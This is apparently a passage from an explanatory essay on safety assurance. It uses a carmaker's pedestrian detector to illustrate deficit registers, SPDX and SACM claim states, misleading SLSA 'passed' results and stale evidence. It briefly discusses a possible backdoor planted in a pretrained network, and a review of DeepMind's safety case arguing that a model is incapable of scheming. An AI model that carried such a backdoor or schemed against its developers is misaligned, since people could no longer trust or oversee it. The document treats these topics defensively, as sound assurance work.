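Bloomfield and Rushby also divide residual doubts into three kinds, by where they arise. Deductiveness doubts concern cases that the argument leaves out, such as a third fault in a system designed to survive two. Evidential doubts concern the evidence, and interior doubts concern individual steps of reasoning. They let a doubt remain if it concerns how well the author justified a step, but require developers to resolve any suspicion that the step itself is wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds contextual doubts, which concern outside conditions that the developer doesn't control, such as a rise in night driving. It suggests monitoring the system in use as one way to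 manage them.

The evaluators finish by writing what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement. It gives their decision and reasons, including which doubts they explored and what evidence could have disproved the case. They can judge the system safe or unsafe, or declare the case insufficient for a judgement. Without the third option, an evaluator may write "safe" when the evidence is merely thin.

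### A register for the detector

The carmaker can keep its deficits in a register. Each entry should separate what the carmaker checked from what it took on trust, because a single signed document usually involves both. The owner should be someone who can spend money or delay the launch. In the table below, G1 to G5 are claims in the repaired safety argument.

| Field | D1: pretrained network | D2: label checks | D3: training platform | D4: night coverage |
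|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim affected | The detector has no hidden behaviour (part of G1) | The labels are clean (G3) | The detector learned from the audited images (G2) | The data is representative (G4) and the detector reaches the required rate (G5) |
| What the carmaker checked | The file's digest matches the one in the public repository | The supplier's signature on "annotators per image: 3" | The platform's signature, and the digests of the code and original images | Results by light level: 12 misses in 100 night images |
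| Taken on trust, and from whom | From the network's author: nobody planted images | From the supplier: three people labelled each image separately | From the platform's operator: no other job changed the saved copies of the images | From the supplier: the night images show typical roads |
| Likely counter-evidence | A logo or pattern that makes the detector miss people | Invoices for two annotators, or many errors in a relabelled sample | Saved copies that differ from freshly resized ones | Already found: the night miss rate is about 12% |
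| Effect if false | The car could miss people in situations that nobody tested | The detector learned from worse labels, which tests on fresh labels would partly reveal | The image audit says little about the weights, but their test results still hold | The miss rate in use is 3.75%, above the 2% limit |
| Treatment | Add a radar that can brake alone, then consider accepting the remaining risk | Relabel the test set and a sample of the training set | Retrain without shared caches, then repeat the tests | Allow use in daylight only until the detector passes a new night test |
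| Owner | Head of vehicle safety | Head of data quality | Head of machine learning | Chief engineer |
| Expiry or trigger | One year, a reported backdoor, or a change to the radar or network | A new delivery or labelling firm | Any change to the platform | A passed night test, or evidence of use after dark |

The carmaker might reasonably accept what remains of D1 only if the radar makes the argument less sensitive to a backdoor. Engineers can test this by forcing the camera's detector to report "nobody there" and checking whether the car still brakes for a dummy. If it doesn't brake, D1 remains significant, and the carmaker may have to start from a different network.

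For D2, relabelling 5,000 pedestrians in the test set would take about 320 hours at the rate given earlier. The carmaker could then cite its own error rates and drop the unproved claim "annotators per image: 3" from the argument, which is sometimes the easiest way to deal with such a claim.

D3 involves a 31-hour training job, so repeating it on an isolated platform probably costs less than a long argument for accepting the risk.

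D4 shouldn't stay in the register as a mere gap in knowledge. The carmaker has already found counter-evidence, and it defeats the claim that the detector meets the 2% limit. Restricting the detector to daylight changes the claim to one that the daytime results support. To restore night driving, which makes up 25% of use, the detector would need a night miss rate *m* such that

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × *m* ≤ 2%

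which gives *m* ≤ 5%. On 1,250 fresh night images with one pedestrian each, it could miss at most 47 people if the carmaker wants the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval to stay below 5%. (This treats the daytime miss rate as exactly 1%.) The entry should include that number, so that nobody can choose a more convenient one after seeing the results.

### "None", "no assertion" and an empty field

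Suppliers and customers often exchange this sort of information as data files, and careless software can misread an empty field as a claim. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is an open standard for listing what a product contains. Version 3.0.1, published as SPDX (2024), covers AI models and datasets as well as software, and can record their provenance. The project's SPDX version list showed 3.0 as the current series in September 2026.

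SPDX distinguishes "none" from "no assertion". In the older version 2 vocabulary, SPDX's *Individual* entry for "none" defines it as a belief that there is no value, to be used only when the person preparing the document has sufficient evidence. Under the corresponding entry for "no assertion", the preparer makes no claim about the value. Suppose the supplier's file has a field for training images beyond the 400,000 it delivered. If the supplier entered "none", it would be claiming that there were no others, and the carmaker could hold it to that claim. "No assertion" would leave open the possibility of the 30,000 web images in the earlier example.

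An entry of "no assertion" doesn't explain why the value is absent. A beta version of *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, a specification from the standards body Object Management Group, gives three possible reasons in a passage about software licences. The creator may have tried to determine the value and failed, not tried, or chosen not to provide it. The specification distinguishes all three from a missing field, because "no assertion" is at least a "known unknown". The carmaker would respond differently to each reason, so it should ask the supplier to add a note giving the reason.

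Code in the Yocto Project, which people use to build Linux systems for devices, writes "none" when a relationship's list of targets is empty. That is correct if somebody looked everywhere and found nothing, but if a script failed to collect the list, the file would contain a false claim that nobody intended. An ISO/IEC draft of the matching international standard includes a separate vocabulary for whether relationships are complete, which would be useful for training inputs.

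CycloneDX, another format for listing components, is closer to a deficit register. Its declarations let people attach evidence and counter-evidence to a claim, state their confidence in it, and flag whether the assessor is a third party. The flag doesn't show who chose the assessor or what the assessor examined.

Whole safety arguments also have a format, OMG's Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) lists six states for an assertion.

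| State | Meaning | Example from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The author makes the claim and offers support (the default) | The car runs only the tested weights |
| needsSupport | The claim still needs evidence or argument | The training job used the original images |
| assumed | The author takes the claim as true without evidence | The network's author used clean data |
| axiomatic | The claim needs no further support | Every drive takes place in daylight or outside it |
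| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counterargument invalidates the claim | The miss rate in use is at most 2% |
| asCited | The claim takes its truth from another claim that it cites | The radar brakes reliably, as its own safety argument shows |

The default state, "asserted", can mislead because a claim can carry that label before anybody has supported it. In its specification, OMG expects an asserted claim to have a supporting argument but allows that it may belong to an incomplete structure. The label "assumed" shows that evidence is missing but not how much the gap matters. In SACM, one claim can be about another, so the carmaker could explain how much the gap matters in a separate claim.

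Tools may also read the same SACM file differently. Wheeler's *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3* reports that the October 2023 version doesn't fully define what some of its diagrams mean, and the issue is still open. The German research institute fortiss has a machine-readable vocabulary for Goal Structuring Notation that lets authors mark any element as "in doubt" or "defeated".

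### What a "passed" result can hide

A large project has too many attestations for every customer to check, so SLSA defines a verification summary. A verifier checks an artifact and its attestations against a policy and signs the result. Customers who trust the verifier can use the result without seeing the attestations, so the supplier can also keep details of its build process confidential.

The verifier reports the result as either PASSED or FAILED. It has to identify the policy, but it may leave out when it ran the check and which attestations it examined. If the policy requires only a valid signature, a known platform and an approved version of the training code, the detector will pass while all four deficits in the register remain unresolved.

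A passing verification summary can mean very little. *How to use Verification Summary Attestations*, part of Oracle's documentation for the package-checking tool Macaron, includes a summary whose result is PASSED but whose list of verified SLSA levels is empty. The summary contains the full policy, so readers can see that it requires one check of the package's provenance, but a customer's dashboard might show only the word PASSED. One of SLSA's own examples likewise accepts a passing result with the build level marked "unevaluated", and compares this to traditional code signing.

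Such a summary could easily omit the pretrained network. SLSA has an optional field that counts an artifact's dependencies at each level. A verifier that omits the field makes no claim about dependencies, while one that includes it but leaves it empty claims that the artifact has none. That claim would be false for the detector, which depends on the pretrained network, but a screen could show a blank cell in both cases.

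The carmaker could add its open deficits to the summary as an extension field, but SLSA requires consumers to ignore fields they don't recognise. It would be safer for the policy to require that no significant deficits be open, so that the verifier must return FAILED until the owners have dealt with them.

Reporting each check separately also helps, because a single pass mark for a valid signature can hide checks that failed or were never measured. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) describes a record from a working AI system that passed its authenticity check. The reviewers still rejected it because it failed three other checks, including content integrity, and nobody had measured the remaining two.

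### When old evidence should give "unknown"

Evidence can also be genuine but concern the wrong version, the wrong conditions or the wrong date. The carmaker can apply one rule to all of these. Let *e* be the result of a check that supports claim *c* about the file with digest *d*:

- **Pass**, if *e* concerns *d*, covers the conditions in *c*, is still in date, and the check succeeded.
- **Fail**, if those conditions hold and the check failed.
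- **Unknown**, in every other case.

Li and Xia similarly recommend that the relying party record uncertainty, rather than infer a pass, when assurance is out of date or has the wrong scope. If nobody knows which checks apply, the result is also unknown. Otherwise, an empty list of required checks would always pass, because it has no checks that could fail.

Software can apply part of this rule automatically. *Assay* (2026), a system for tracking claims about code, marks its main kind of claim as stale when the digest of any part the claim concerns has changed. The conditions of use need a separate rule, because the detector's digest is the same in Seville and Oslo. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger for evidence about AI agents that does not let evidence transfer from one deployment to another. That is stricter than the carmaker needs,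 because tests in Seville provide some evidence about clear days in Oslo, but it puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to reuse the result.

The register should also record why a result is unknown. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives three reasons why a check on supporting records can fail: a reference is broken, a required record doesn't exist, or a later event has made the record out of date. Finding the right file can fix a broken reference, but the other two problems may require new work. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) separates inconclusive and expired results from contested ones, where the measurements contradict the operator's claims. A contradiction needs urgent investigation, so it should have a different label from an expired certificate.

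It also helps to record the strength of evidence separately from its age. *EA-Graph* (2026), a system that stores facts for coding agents, grades evidence as proven, partial or unknown, and separately marks whether it is stale. An answer that depends on several facts gets the grade of the weakest one, and the system refuses to answer if any of them is stale.

Old failures need more care than the three-way rule provides. If a detector fails its night test and the supplier then changes a single weight, the failed result no longer matches the file and the status becomes unknown, so the supplier's record improves even though the detector has not. *Assay* never discards failed checks. The tool in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) also produces evidence from failures as well as successes, but it replaces the old evidence with the new. The carmaker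 should keep the old failure as a defeater until a new test resolves it.

### Does a register excuse weak evidence?

Once a gap has a number, an owner and a review date, managers may feel that somebody is dealing with it. Marking it "accepted" also takes much less effort than running an audit. A company under pressure to launch could keep a long, orderly register of gaps without improving its poor evidence.

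In one AI safety case, Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers don't want. The company identified several defeaters and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the company had neither estimated the size of the resulting risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They concluded that nobody could accept the residual risks while the defeaters remained unmitigated.

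Counting entries makes the problem worse. The prototype software for Assurance 2.0 can display the number of defeaters that developers examined, as a sign of their diligence. A team that knows its managers watch this number could add thirty trivial defeaters in an afternoon.

A written gap can reassure people who would otherwise have asked questions. Defenders of registers can correctly reply that the evidence was weak anyway and that a written gap is better than a hidden one, but this doesn't answer the objection. Hawkins and colleagues report that separating the two arguments made them clearer and the safety argument shorter, but that doesn't show that anyone built a safer system.

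An entry should restrict what the company can claim or do. For D4, the carmaker has to limit the top claim to daylight driving and make sure the car enforces that limit. For D1, it can't accept the remaining risk until the radar passes its test. If the company could delete an entry without changing a claim, a design, a limit on use or a planned test, the entry is probably just paperwork.

The person who accepts a risk also shouldn't be the one who gains most from an early launch. The reviewers of DeepMind's case suggest that outside reviewers form their own view of the weakest parts before reading the developer's assessment. If the carmaker's reviewers independently list night driving and the pretrained network, that is some evidence that the register covers the important gaps. Anything they list that isn't in the register is a deficit the company missed or left out.

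None of this works at a company that has already decided to launch regardless of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in their discussion of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes that their methods can't work without a genuine safety culture. A dated register would still help a regulator. If it listed the detector's 12% miss rate at night in January, and the car went on sale in March with the detector enabled after dark, the regulator would know to ask the chief engineer why.
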